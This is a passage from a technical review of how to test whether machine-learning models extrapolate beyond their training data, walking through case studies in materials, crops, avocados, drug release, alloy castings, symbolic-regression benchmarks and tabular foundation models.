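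The same limit applies to comparisons between models. If two models are equally good and the conditions are independent, the probability that one particular model wins at all five Inconel pressures is 1/32. The probability that either model does so is twice that, about 6%, so even winning at all five would not meet the usual 5% threshold. With eight conditions, the probability that either model wins all eight is under 1%, but the probability that either wins at least seven is 7%.

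Even fewer tests are available for extrapolation in one direction. The chemist has 60 measurements at six temperatures, but only those at 350 K test predictions above the range of the other data. Ten measurements at 360 K would add a second test, whereas a hundred more replicates at 350 K would only measure the error there more precisely.

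## What held-out conditions have shown in real datasets

Researchers in several fields have scored the same models on the same data with both random splits and held-out conditions. Scores were usually lower on held-out conditions, but the drop ranged from almost nothing to all of a model's apparent accuracy. In some datasets the ranking of the models also changed, which matters more to someone choosing between them.

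### New families of materials

Meredig and colleagues introduced LOCO, which holds out clusters of similar samples, and made this kind of comparison on three materials datasets. The targets were the critical temperature of superconductors (below which they conduct electricity without resistance), a performance measure for thermoelectric materials (which turn heat into electricity) and the fatigue strength of steels. The models were a random forest, ridge regression and a nearest-neighbour model, which returns the measured value of the most similar training sample. The table gives the median Pearson correlation between predicted and measured values over 2 to 10 folds or clusters.

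| Dataset | Model | Random cross-validation | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | Random forest | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| | Ridge regression | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Thermoelectrics | Random forest | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| | Ridge regression | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Steel fatigue | Random forest | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 0.96 | 0.05 |
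| | Ridge regression | 0.98 | −0.41 |

The gap is widest for steel. In random cross-validation all three models had a correlation of at least 0.96, including the nearest-neighbour model, which cannot extrapolate. Nearly every steel must therefore have a close relative in the dataset, so a high score does not show whether a model has learned how composition affects strength or is copying the strength of a similar steel. The LOCO correlations for steel varied by about 0.3 with the number of clusters, so the models' ranking under LOCO is uncertain.

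With random folds, the model predicted a high critical temperature for yttrium barium copper oxide, a famous high-temperature superconductor, because other copper oxides were in the training data. When LOCO removed them from the training data, the model predicted a below-average critical temperature. Someone screening candidates with that model would have passed over one of the best materials in the dataset. Meredig and colleagues concluded that such models are more useful for choosing the next experiment than for screening a whole list once. They cite earlier work in which always testing the material with the least certain prediction reached the copper oxides in fewer experiments than an unguided search.

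Part of the drop in scores under LOCO comes from the clustering method. When Meredig and colleagues widened the clusters in their artificial data until they merged into a single cloud, a random forest's correlation still fell from 0.82 to 0.50. K-means splits any cloud into the requested number of pieces, so the model must predict for an unseen region even if the data contain no distinct families. Correlation also ignores constant errors, which can make LOCO results look better than they are.

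### Simple and flexible models

Muckley and colleagues tested whether flexible models keep their advantage over simple ones when extrapolating. They split each of their nine datasets ten times at random and ten times by LOCO, each time into training, validation and test sets.

Their simple model was a straight line fitted to a single computed feature. To find the feature, they generated half a million candidates per split by multiplying two to five columns, each raised to some power or replaced by its logarithm. They kept the candidate with the highest squared correlation with the target in the validation set. For fish weight, one such feature combined the fish's width, height and two of its length measurements, and had a squared correlation of 0.98 with weight. The flexible models were a random forest and a small neural network, trained on all the original columns with the software's default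 settings.

They measured error as the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the test values. The table gives the corresponding R² in brackets, which is 1 − e² for an error ratio of e.

| | Random splits | LOCO splits |
|---|---|---|
| Line on one feature, median error ratio | 0.67 (0.55) | 0.81 (0.34) |
| Flexible models, median error ratio | 0.33 (0.89) | 0.77 (0.41) |
| Share of comparisons won by the line | 13% | About 40% |

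The flexible models had half the line's error on random splits but only about 5% less under leave-one-cluster-out (LOCO) validation. Most of this change came from the flexible models, whose error ratio more than doubled while the line's rose by a fifth. Neither did well on unfamiliar clusters, so the result is better evidence that flexibility stops helping than that simple models extrapolate accurately. The line did best for fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, where it beat the flexible models in almost every LOCO split. In both datasets the computed features had squared correlations above 0.85 with the target, and Muckley and colleagues suggest using this correlation as a rough guide to when a line will be good enough.

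The comparison favours the line because its feature search used the measured values in the validation set, which the flexible models never saw. Under LOCO the validation set consisted of whole clusters, so the line benefited from information about an additional region of the data. The default settings may also have held the flexible models back, although Muckley and colleagues chose them deliberately, reasoning that tuning often improves interpolation but worsens extrapolation.

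The LOCO training sets could also be much smaller, with as little as 10% of the data, compared with 80% in a random split. Having less training data may explain some of the flexible models' loss.

Muckley and colleagues also gave the computed feature to the flexible models as an extra input. In most cases, the models' extrapolation error fell or stayed the same. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a good feature, regardless of which model uses it.

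### Repeated rows and new seasons

Some of the largest gaps between random and held-out scores come from copied data. In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026) got an R² of 0.99 for their model of wheat and maize yields on a random split of 414 rows. They then found that the table had only 46 distinct yields, one for each crop in each of 23 years. Joining the yields to a temperature file with nine readings per year had copied each yield into nine rows.

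The table shows the scores of boosted trees, which predicted yield from pesticide use, temperature and soil variables, but not from the year.

| Data and split | RMSE, tonnes per hectare | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 414 rows, random folds | 0.060 | 0.994 |
| 414 rows, each year held out in turn | 0.818 | −0.20 |
| 46 rows, random folds | 0.503 | 0.54 |
| 46 rows, each year held out in turn | 0.651 | 0.24 |
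| 46 rows, each year predicted from earlier years only | 0.817 | −0.40 |

Removing the copies lowered the R² from 0.994 to 0.54 with the same type of split. Holding out whole years lowered it further, because wheat and maize have the same pesticide and temperature values in a given year, and random folds can leave one crop in the training data while the other is in the test data.

When Asif and colleagues held out each year in turn, a straight line through each crop's yields over time had an RMSE of 0.243. Every RMSE in the table was worse than that, except the 0.060 from the copied rows. When the researchers gave the other models the year as well, the result of the comparison then depended on whether the test was interpolation or extrapolation.

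| Model | Each year held out in turn | Each year predicted from earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line for each crop | 0.243 | 0.317 |
| Random forest with the year | 0.141 | 0.333 |
| Boosted trees with the year | 0.207 | 0.323 |

Almost every year in the first test has measured years on both sides, so the forest can follow the bends in the yield curve and clearly beats the line. In the second test the model always has to predict beyond its last training year, and the forest only ties with the line. It does no worse probably because the next year's yield is usually close to the last one, so a constant prediction adds little error over such a short distance. Asif and colleagues repeated the comparison on 35 years of official United Nations data, with the same result. The forest's RMSE was 0.202 against the line's 0.292 in the first test, and 0.336 against 0.339 in the second. A planner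 who saw only the first test would have chosen the forest for forecasting, where it had almost no advantage.

Holding out years did not catch every problem. Asif and colleagues trained a forest to predict the errors of the straight line, and including pesticide use appeared to help. It reduced the RMSE by 0.085 with whole years held out and by 0.069 in forecasts, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. But the pesticide figures fell by exactly 989.2 tonnes every year from 2001 to 2013, which suggests interpolation, so the column effectively encoded the year. In the longer official dataset, which has a different and mostly imputed pesticide series, the gain vanished and the pesticide column made forecasts slightly worse. Splitting a dataset cannot expose an artefact that runs through both the training and test years, so the second source was necessary.

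### New fruit and new storage

Mudau, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026), in *Beyond Group Splits*, compared three ways of splitting one dataset, each testing predictions further from the training data than the last. They predicted how many days an avocado had left before it spoiled, using 8,834 photographs of 426 fruits. A camera photographed each fruit daily, either in cold storage at 10 °C or in one of two warmer regimes. A network pretrained on everyday photographs turned each image into numerical features, and a small network trained on those features predicted the remaining days.

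| What the test set contained | RMSE, days | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 2.37 | 0.74 |
| Whole fruits absent from training | 3.12 | 0.55 |
| A whole storage regime absent from training | 5.18 | −0.23 |

The first two tests trained on about the same share of the data, so a smaller training set does not explain the rise in error from 2.37 to 3.12 days. Successive photographs of a fruit look much alike, and with random splits the model can recognise a test fruit from training photographs taken on other days. Mudau and colleagues found the difference consistently when they compared the errors fruit by fruit. A shop that photographs new avocados under familiar storage conditions should expect the 3.12-day error.

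The third score is much worse than the reference error of 4.68 days, but the comparison is unfair to the model. The reference error comes from always predicting the average over all images, including those from the storage regime under test, and nobody would know that average in advance. The avocados in cold storage had 7.75 days left on average, compared with about 3 days in the warmer regimes. Judging from the errors and averages reported for each regime, a constant prediction based on the other two regimes would have been wrong by about 6 days, so the model was still slightly useful in an unseen regime.

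The model's RMSE was 5.92 days with cold storage held out, against 3.82 and 3.71 days for the warmer regimes. This is probably because a photograph shows how ripe a fruit is but not how fast it will ripen. Two avocados that look identical ripen at different rates at 10 °C and at room temperature, and the model had no temperature input. The warmer regimes had R² values of about −2.3 despite their smaller errors, because their remaining lifetimes vary little.

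### New laboratories

Missing inputs are an even greater problem when the data come from many laboratories. Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Information Limits of In Vitro Drug Release*, studied tiny particles of PLGA, a biodegradable polymer that releases a drug slowly into the body. Their dataset combined 321 formulations from 113 publications. They described the early part of each release curve by a power law,

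fraction released = K tⁿ,

where t is time and K and n are constants fitted to that curve. They then predicted K, n and the fraction released in the first 24 hours from 15 inputs, such as particle size, polymer composition and properties of the drug. Their model combined a random forest, boosted trees and a support vector machine (a method that, like a Gaussian process, compares new inputs with the training inputs).

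| Target | R², ten folds of formulations | R², each study held out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent n | 0.156 | −0.061 |
| Constant K | 0.169 | −0.040 |
| Release in 24 hours | 0.100 | −0.180 |

Each formulation is one row, so the first column is close to ordinary random cross-validation, in which formulations from the same publication can appear in both the training and test sets. Even these scores are low, and they fall to about zero when the test formulations come from a study absent from the training data. To check their procedure, Sharma and colleagues replaced the real target with a known linear function of the inputs. The model then had an R² of almost exactly 1 with both splits.

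Two weaknesses limit what the individual numbers show. A plain random forest scored higher in the first test, including 0.338 for n, but Sharma and colleagues did not test it on held-out studies. They did test ridge regression that way, and its R² ranged from −0.30 to 0.07 across the three targets. The results for K are also hard to reconcile, because RMSE fell slightly, from 0.185 to 0.179, while R² fell too, which cannot happen on a fixed set of formulations. The general failure to transfer is still clear, because the combined model's R² is below zero for all three targets.

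Unusual inputs did not explain the failures on new studies. By the leverage measure, 297 of the 300 formulations used for n and K lay within the normal range of the data, and leverage was almost unrelated to the size of the error. Among publications with at least two formulations, differences between studies accounted for 70% of the variance in n, 64% in K and 46% in 24-hour release. Sharma and colleagues suspect that these differences come from details that publications seldom report, such as stirring speed, the rate of solvent removal and the particles' internal porosity. They call this an interpretation because they had no measurements of these variables. Some of the variance between studies may reflect the different drugs studied.

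If their interpretation is right, the same reported inputs lead to different results in different laboratories, which is not covariate shift. Users therefore cannot tell when a prediction will fail from any distance calculated from those inputs. A few trial batches from the new laboratory might help more than another hundred published formulations, because they would show how that laboratory differs from the others.

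### Eight levels of recycled metal

*Machine Learning Prediction of Porosity in Low-Pressure-Cast AlSi7Mg Alloy* (Piatkowski, Siwiec and colleagues, 2026) holds out levels of one controlled variable, whereas the cases so far hold out groups such as studies or fruits. Holding out levels makes it possible to separate extrapolation from interpolation. The researchers measured porosity, the percentage of a polished section that consists of pores, in 160 aluminium wheel castings. The share of recycled metal ranged from 60% to 95% in steps of five points. At each level they made ten castings with added manganese, which can counteract the effects of iron in recycled metal, and ten without.

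Researchers held out each of the eight levels in turn and compared 13 types of model. The best was a six-term regression formula built from the recycled share and its square, the iron content, an indicator for added manganese, and the products of this indicator with the first two variables. Its RMSE over all the held-out castings was 0.169 percentage points, with an R² of 0.991. A neural network had an RMSE of 0.260, a random forest 0.749 and a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel 1.071.

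| Held-out recycled share | Mean porosity without manganese | Mean porosity with manganese | RMSE of the best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.380 | 0.290 | 0.105 |
| 65% | 0.771 | 0.530 | 0.200 |
| 70% | 1.961 | 0.540 | 0.181 |
| 75% | 2.641 | 1.148 | 0.124 |
| 80% | 3.271 | 1.468 | 0.198 |
| 85% | 4.611 | 2.358 | 0.106 |
| 90% | 4.981 | 3.038 | 0.220 |
| 95% | 6.111 | 4.208 | 0.175 |

Only the first and last rows test extrapolation, since the other six levels lie between measured ones. The formula's errors there, 0.105 and 0.175, are no larger than its errors in the middle of the range. They are also well below the RMSE from using the mean porosity at the nearest measured level, which is about 0.32 at 60% and 1.15 at 95%. Without the 95% level, the highest porosity in the training data is about 5%, so a random forest's predictions must be more than one point too low for the castings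 without manganese.

The second-best formula replaced iron with a weighted sum of iron and manganese. Its overall RMSE of 0.208 was higher than the best formula's, as was its error at 60% recycled metal (0.189), but its error at 95% was lower (0.134). A foundry that wanted to go above 95% would have some reason to prefer it, although one level is very little evidence.

The 160 castings provide fewer than 160 independent tests. When Piatkowski and colleagues averaged the ten castings in each condition and repeated the analysis on the 16 averages, the RMSE only changed from 0.1691 to 0.1686. The ten castings in a condition must therefore be nearly identical, and the error is almost entirely the formula's misfit at each level. The team deliberately avoided random splits, so the study does not show how much those would have overstated the models' accuracy. They also chose the best formula using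 the same held-out scores they report, and they cannot recalculate the results because their records lack the complete table of inputs.

Each edge test extrapolates by only five percentage points. Piatkowski and colleagues had measured porosity at 50% and 55% recycled metal as well, but left those castings out of the modelling because they had no chemical analyses for them. The final formula, fitted to all eight levels, can still be checked at 50%. Without manganese, it reduces to

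porosity = −0.18 − 12.8 × (iron content in %).

Ten points below its range, the formula with an R² of 0.991 predicts an impossible negative value for any iron content, whereas the measured average was 0.160%. Piatkowski and colleagues warn against using the formula outside 60% to 95%, and this calculation supports the warning.

### When a held-out group is not new

Holding out whole groups can also make a test look harder than it is. In their study of Pakistani crops, Asif and colleagues analysed, besides the national table, 464 wheat yields from 36 districts of Punjab over 13 seasons. When whole seasons were held out instead of random folds, the RMSE of boosted trees rose only from 0.240 to 0.258 tonnes per hectare, and that of a random forest from 0.334 to 0.340. Differences between districts explained 85% of the variance and those between seasons only 7%, so a new season was not very different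 from the old ones. Holding out whole districts would probably have produced a much larger gap, because the models identified each district only by a label.

Li and colleagues found the same effect on a much larger scale, in databases of up to a million computed materials. They mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. When they left out one element at a time, the best model, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements in one database. Boosted trees reached that level for 68%. Predicting a left-out class of crystal symmetry was even easier, because a slight distortion of a cubic crystal puts it in a different class. Removing every cubic crystal therefore leaves near-copies in the training data.

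To see which tests were hard, Li and colleagues projected the models' inputs or internal representations onto a two-dimensional map and calculated how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. When they left magnesium out of training, 76% of the magnesium compounds still fell in well-covered regions. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside those regions. R² was close to zero for these compounds and above 0.9 for the oxygen compounds inside. In another test, models trained on simpler compounds predict those with five or more elements. Li and colleagues found that 92% of its test materials lay inside the region covered by the training data, although other researchers had used the test as evidence that large models can extrapolate.

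Smaller datasets can show this too. In a set of about 1,200 structures containing only the six neighbouring metals from chromium to copper, boosted trees reached an R² of 0.87 to 0.93 on compounds of a left-out metal, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

On tests outside the regions covered by the training data, adding more data of the same kind did not reduce error and sometimes increased it. The graph network's error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold as its training set, which contained no hydrogen, grew from 10,000 to a million materials. Over the same range, its error on materials like those in the training set kept falling.

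The density map requires only the inputs of the test materials, so scientists can draw one before measuring anything. It is a rough guide, because some materials in dense regions still had large errors and the boundary between dense and sparse regions depends on a threshold that Li and colleagues chose. Its reliability also depends on whether the inputs include the important variables. The computed energy of a crystal depends on its atoms and their positions, which the databases record completely. In the drug-release data, almost all the formulations were in regions well covered by the training data, according to a similar measure, yet predictions for new studies failed, most likely because important variables were missing from the table.

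### Whether the best model stays the best

In Li and colleagues' tests, the models' ranking on random splits predicted their ranking well for easy extrapolation and poorly for hard extrapolation. When they left out a class of crystal symmetry, the order of the models closely followed their order on random splits. For the three hardest elements to leave out, hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, a random forest came first or second, although it had the largest error of the five models on a random split of the same database. A language model that reads text descriptions of crystals ranked third on the random split but last in most of the tests with a left-out element. One likely cause is that it receives each element only as a label.

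Newer models show a similar pattern in BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN lead on its random splits but fall behind on its grouped splits. Each dataset has at least 100 training rows, so the benchmark does not cover studies as small as the typical waterjet experiment.

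## Building a test from a known physical law

The chemist can use a known physical law to calculate the right rate constant at 400 K, which the measurements cannot provide. In the held-out tests, the chemist had to remove some of the training data to test further from it, and could not test beyond the measured range. If the chemist instead generates artificial measurements from Arrhenius' law, they can keep the training set the same and test at any temperature where the law holds.

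The chemist can also vary the design of the experiment. The first row of the table copies the original design, and each other row changes one feature. Each row gives the typical error at 400 K over many artificial datasets, measured against the law itself.

| Artificial experiment | Straight line in T, error in ln k | Straight line in 1/T, error in ln k |
|---|---|---|
| Ten measurements at each of six temperatures from 300 to 350 K, noise 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.048 |
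| One measurement at each temperature | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| A hundred measurements at each temperature | 0.77 | 0.015 |
| Noise 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.024 |
| Six temperatures spread evenly from 300 to 375 K | 0.45 | 0.030 |

More measurements and lower noise reduce the error of the line in 1/T, because that error comes entirely from noise. They barely reduce the error of the line in T, because the line has the wrong form, and only measurements at higher temperatures reduce that error substantially. The chemist could not tell from a single real dataset whether an error came from noise or from the wrong form.

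### The procedure

Building such a test takes seven steps.

1. Choose a law that resembles the process under study, and write down the conditions in which it holds.
2. Set the training region to the ranges that the experiment could reach.
3. Draw as many samples as the experiment would have, and place them as unevenly as the experimenter would.
4. Add noise of a realistic size and kind.
5. Place test points at several set distances outside the training region, and score each distance separately.
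6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times with fresh random numbers, refitting the models each time.
7. Compare the errors with the noise floor, with simple baselines and with the true formula after fitting its constants to the same samples.

The law used to generate the data determines which models the test will favour. In the porous catalyst, the mechanism changes at 370 K, so a test that uses the plain Arrhenius law at 400 K would favour a model that overpredicts the rate there. The chemist should either stop the test at 370 K or use a law that includes the change.

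Random sample positions are the easiest to generate but rarely look like laboratory data. Drawing 130 random points from the ranges of the Inconel data gives 130 different pressures, while the real data have only five. The extra pressures give a flexible model far more information about the shape of the curve. The synthetic data should therefore use the same grid as the experiment, with the same gaps and replicates.

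The simulated noise should also match the noise of the real instrument. If outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, noise of 10% of each output is 0.5 for an output of 5, while noise of 10% of the root-mean-square output is 5.8 everywhere, which is larger than the output of 5 itself. If replicates in the real experiment share a calibration error, the generator should draw one shift for each condition and add it to all the replicates in that condition.

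The test values, by contrast, can come straight from the law without noise, because the aim is to measure the model's error. A perfect model would then have zero error, so the true formula, with its constants fitted to the same noisy samples, is a more useful reference than the noise floor for new measurements. For the chemist this is the line in 1/T, with an error of 0.048 at 400 K. If even this fitted formula predicts badly at a test condition, the training samples do not determine the answer there.

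Each repetition gives an independent dataset, unlike the folds of cross-validation, which share samples. With 200 repetitions, the RMSE at a given distance has a relative standard error of about 5%. The chemist will have only one real dataset, so the spread of the errors also matters. With one measurement at each temperature, the line in 1/T has a typical error of 0.15, but about one dataset in 20 gives an error above 0.30, enough to make the predicted rate wrong by a quarter or more.

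### Where benchmarks get their laws and ranges

The largest collections of known laws come from research on symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data. For *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) collected 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and 20 harder ones from other textbooks. The lecture equations have one to nine input variables. For each equation they generated 100,000 rows of data, drawing every variable uniformly between 1 and 5. They adjusted a range only where the formula would otherwise divide by zero or take the square root of a negative number.

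SRBench, the standard benchmark for such programs, builds on this collection. The Cava Lab lists 130 SRBench problems with a known formula and 122 without. Researchers split the rows of each problem at random, so the test points fall in the same ranges as the training points. The newest programs score close to the maximum on this test. *MorphingNet* (2026) reports an R² above 0.999 on 96 to 97% of the 130 problems at the three lower noise levels, with up to 10,000 training rows. Such a score is evidence that a program interpolates accurately from plentiful data, but it has little bearing on a study with 50 samples.

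Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, criticize the uniform range from 1 to 5 because it makes even the speed of light a variable. It also turns different laws into the same dataset. Friction (a coefficient times a force) and the force on a charge (a charge times a field) both become the product of two numbers between 1 and 5. About a quarter of the problems have such duplicates. Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt the datasets with fixed physical constants and ranges from typical experiments in standard units, usually spanning a factor of 100 on a logarithmic scale. A second set includes extra columns that do not affect the output, as many real tables do.

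Tests built from known laws also show that a narrow range of data can make two laws indistinguishable. At a thousandth of the speed of light, for example, the momentum in Einstein's theory exceeds the classical value by 0.00005%, far less than the noise in most measurements. No model could learn the relativistic correction from such data, so a good score at half the speed of light would mostly reflect whether the model happened to curve upwards.

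But test points far outside the training range can also fail to separate two formulas. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² and x² + log x. The logarithm adds 17% at x = 2 but less than 0.05% at x = 100, where any noise in the values can hide it. *ERBench* therefore checks whether a program finds the right formula. The missing logarithm matters less to a scientist who only needs predictions at large x.

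ERBench keeps the published input ranges for older formulas. For formulas collected from Wikipedia, a language model proposed the ranges and the researchers checked them. For randomly generated formulas, they looked for a large box of input values where the formula is defined. Within these ranges, they mostly sampled in clusters rather than uniformly. In one of their tests, PySR, a program that evolves formulas by mutation and recombination, found up to about 10% more of the correct formulas from uniform samples than from clustered ones, so a benchmark with uniform sampling can make a method look better than it would on clustered data.

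Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) designed *LLM-SRBench* so that language models could not answer its problems from memory. In one part, LSR-Transform, they solved Feynman equations for a different variable and kept the original data wherever the new formula was defined. In the other, LSR-Synth, they combined known terms with an invented one, such as an unusual saturation term in a reaction rate, and computed the data numerically. For problems that unfold over time, the last 500 of 5,000 time points test extrapolation. If the points are evenly spaced, the test period is only a ninth as long as the training period, but every method they tried still had larger errors there than within the training range.

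### Moving the whole test range

Testing at several distances from the training range can reverse the ranking of the programs. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers*, shifted every variable's range by k times its width, for values of k from 0 to 128. A variable with a training range of 1 to 5 has a test range of 5 to 9 for k = 1 and of 513 to 517 for k = 128. If a shift would make the formula undefined, they moved that variable as far as it could go and held it there while they kept shifting the others. They counted a problem as solved if the program's formula had an R² of at least 0.99 on the shifted points.

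On 99 Feynman problems without noise, the best program at k = 0 solved 97% there but only 38% at k = 128. This program pairs a pretrained network with a tree search that rewards a close fit. PySR, given 30 minutes for each formula, solved 78% at k = 128. With 10% noise in the training data, the first program still had the best score at k = 0, but it fell from 90% there to under 5% at k = 128, where PySR solved 51%.

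The R² threshold accounts for part of this fall, because it becomes stricter as the test range moves away from the training range. For the formula y = x, an R² of 0.99 allows an RMSE of 0.115, a tenth of the standard deviation of x. That is about 4% of the average output between 1 and 5, but only 0.02% between 513 and 517. If a program found the right form, y = cx, and estimated c from the 40,000 training samples with 10% noise, the standard error of c would be 0.05%, and the right form would pass the test at k = 128 only about a third of the time. The RMSE as a percentage of the output would be easier to interpret at such distances.

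The units of the inputs also matter when a model is pretrained. Wang and colleagues trained their own network on inputs close to zero. On the materials problems of LSR-Synth, where temperatures run from 273 to 543, it solved 26% within the training range. With rescaled inputs, it solved 84%. A test with every input between 1 and 5 would not have exposed this weakness.

### A test on 316 equations

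In the paper with the damped oscillator, Tenachi and colleagues also ran a much larger test, close to the procedure above. They used 316 equations: 120 Feynman equations, 111 from LSR-Transform and 85 from LSR-Synth. They recomputed every table from its equation, which let them set the sample size, noise and ranges themselves.

The training sets had 50, 200 or 2,000 samples, with noise of 0%, 1% or 10% of each output. The ranges of an equation's variables form its training box, and the 2,000 test points came either from this box or from a shell around it. To build the shell, Tenachi and colleagues doubled every variable's range about its centre, drew points from the larger box and discarded those inside the training box. They drew each dataset three times and took the median score.

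The comparison covered the four tabular foundation models of the oscillator test (TabPFN-3, TabICLv2, Real-TabPFN-2.5 and TabDPT) and six baselines that need training on each dataset: three neural networks, the boosted-tree program CatBoost, a Gaussian process and ridge regression. Each baseline ran with default settings, with the best of 25 random configurations, and with an average of several good configurations. Each foundation model ran with one pass over the table and with eight. This gave 26 entries, which were ranked on every task by a measure equivalent to R².

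TabPFN-3 had the best average rank in every breakdown, even against tuned baselines, except that the Gaussian process beat its single-pass version at 2,000 samples. In the shell, the average ranks moved closer together and the order of the models changed more than under any other variation, which Tenachi and colleagues interpret as the models converging on a common failure. With 2,000 samples, TabPFN-3 had an average rank of 8.47 in the shell, compared with 9.85 for the best baseline, the tuned Gaussian process. An entry in the middle of the field would have averaged 13.5.

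This is evidence that TabPFN-3 is a good default for data from smooth physical laws, especially inside the box. The evidence is much weaker for the shell, because ranks don't show the size of the errors. A model can rank first with a useless prediction if the others are worse, and in the oscillator test none of the models continued the oscillation. Taking the median of three draws also discards the worst one, which is the case a laboratory with a single dataset has to worry about. Tuning may have done little for the baselines in the shell because each configuration was scored on a fifth of the training samples, all from inside the box. With 50 samples, the tuned baselines also had only 40 rows to learn from, while the foundation models had all 50.

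Tenachi and colleagues also checked the models' uncertainty. With 10% noise, the foundation models' 80% prediction intervals contained about 80% of the test values, as they should. Without noise, coverage rose towards 100% as the training set grew, and was near 100% for the two TabPFN models from 200 samples onwards. The intervals were too wide because they shrank more slowly than the errors. One possible cause is that the synthetic tables used in pretraining have noise in every variable, but TabICLv2 was also pretrained on such tables and was less affected. This check covered only the Feynman equations and only points inside the box, so it does not show how often the intervals fail outside it.

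### Checking for leaks from pretraining

A foundation model could do well on a known law because similar tables were in its pretraining data. This is a risk for the Feynman equations, which account for about 118 of the 1,053 datasets surveyed for TabArena, a benchmark for tabular models. Tenachi and colleagues therefore checked the pretraining datasets listed for the two models whose pretraining included real tables, TabDPT (122 datasets) and Real-TabPFN-2.5 (43 datasets). Neither list contains a Feynman equation or a continuous target computed from a formula.

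Checking dataset names cannot rule out a leak, because someone may have published a table generated from the same equation under another name. Tenachi and colleagues therefore tested whether exposure to a dataset in pretraining improves a model's results on it. They compared TabDPT's average rank on 28 regression datasets from its pretraining list with its average rank on 37 similar datasets that it was not pretrained on, and did the same for models that were not pretrained on either group. If exposure had helped TabDPT, its rank should have been better on the first group by an unusually large gap. The gap was within the range of the unexposed models at every training size, and some models with no pretraining had larger gaps. The check on Real-TabPFN-2.5 gave the same result, but it used only one dataset in each group.

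Tenachi and colleagues estimate that the audit cannot detect an effect smaller than about one place in the ranking. Even an undetected leak of real tables could not explain why TabPFN-3 ranks best, because it was trained only on synthetic tables.

They then asked whether the models use physical units. Units restrict the form a law can take. For example, kinetic energy depends on mass and speed, and the only combination of these with the units of energy is mass times speed squared, so someone who knows the units only has to find a constant. More generally, Buckingham's theorem reduces a law of n variables with r independent units to a function of n − r dimensionless combinations, multiplied by a factor that the units fix.

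A model that had learned this structure should be more accurate on problems with few such combinations, even if the table has many columns. Every model's error tracked the number of columns, and for most models the number of combinations explained little more. TabPFN-3's lead was largest on the 26 problems with no free combinations, but these are all pure power laws, so their simple form is a more likely explanation than learned structure. The models received numbers without units, so the test could not show whether they would use units if given them.

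### How the shell changes with the number of variables

Doubling every range makes the test much harder for equations with many variables. If every range has half-width w, the training box in d dimensions has volume (2w)ᵈ and the doubled box has volume (4w)ᵈ, so the training box fills a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the doubled one. Tenachi and colleagues discarded the points inside the training box on the grounds that most of the draws would otherwise have tested interpolation, but that fraction is never more than half.

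Each variable of a random point in the doubled box has a 1/2 probability of being outside its training range. With d variables, the average number outside is (d/2)/(1 − 2⁻ᵈ) among points with at least one outside.

| Number of variables | Training box as a share of the doubled box | Average number of variables outside their range, in the shell | Share of shell points with only one variable outside |
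|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 1.3 | 67% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.7 | 43% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.6 | 16% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 4.5 | 2% |

Errors from several variables can compound. Suppose the law is a product of the inputs, the training ranges end at 5, and a model treats every larger value as 5, as a decision tree does. With one variable at 7, the true output is 1.4 times the prediction, and with four at 7 it is 3.8 times. An average over equations with one to nine variables therefore mixes mild and severe extrapolation, and a model's average rank depends on how many equations of each kind the collection contains.

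For a workshop that wants to raise only the pressure to 6,000 bar, the relevant points are those with one variable outside the training range. Grouping the shell's results by how many variables are outside that range, or extending one variable at a time, would make them easier to compare with the workshop's plan.

A symmetric shell can also include values for which the law makes no sense. Doubling the Feynman collection's usual range of 1 to 5 gives −1 to 7. The test would then include negative masses, and an inverse-square law would have huge outputs near zero distance, where a few points could determine the squared error. Doubling the range on a logarithmic scale gives 0.45 to 11.2, which avoids both problems.

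### Following one process outwards

*Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* tests extrapolation on a single process, heat flow in a rod. The rod is one metre long and starts at 20 °C. Its right end suddenly rises to 80 °C while its left end stays at 20 °C. Time is expressed as the Fourier number, Fo = αt/L², where α is the thermal diffusivity (how quickly heat spreads through the material), t the time and L the length. The models train on Fourier numbers from 0.001 to 0.009 (100 to 900 seconds after the jump), then predict temperatures at earlier times, down to 0.0006 (60 seconds), and later times, up to 0.012 (1,200 seconds).

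Predicting heat flow backwards is harder than predicting it forwards. Heat flow smooths out sharp differences in temperature, so small errors tend to fade when predicting forwards. Predicting backwards means recovering a sharper profile from a smoother one, which amplifies small errors. A benchmark that averages over many laws would hide this difference.

The researchers tested a recurrent network (an LSTM that reads sequences in both directions) and a physics-informed neural network (PINN), which they trained both to match the data and to satisfy the heat equation at chosen points. Each network had a standard version and one adapted to the problem, for example by giving the LSTM the square root of the Fourier number (Fo). The standard LSTM had an R² of 0.82 at Fo = 0.0009 and 0.99 at Fo = 0.0091, and the standard PINN had 0.60 and 0.97. The adapted versions did much better.

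The study does not report a simple baseline, but one is easy to calculate by copying the training temperature profile at 0.009 for later times and the one at 0.001 for earlier times.

| Fourier number | R² of the copied profile | R² of the adapted LSTM | R² of the adapted PINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00075 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| 0.0009 | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.9997 |
| 0.0091 | 0.99998 | 0.9989 | 0.99995 |

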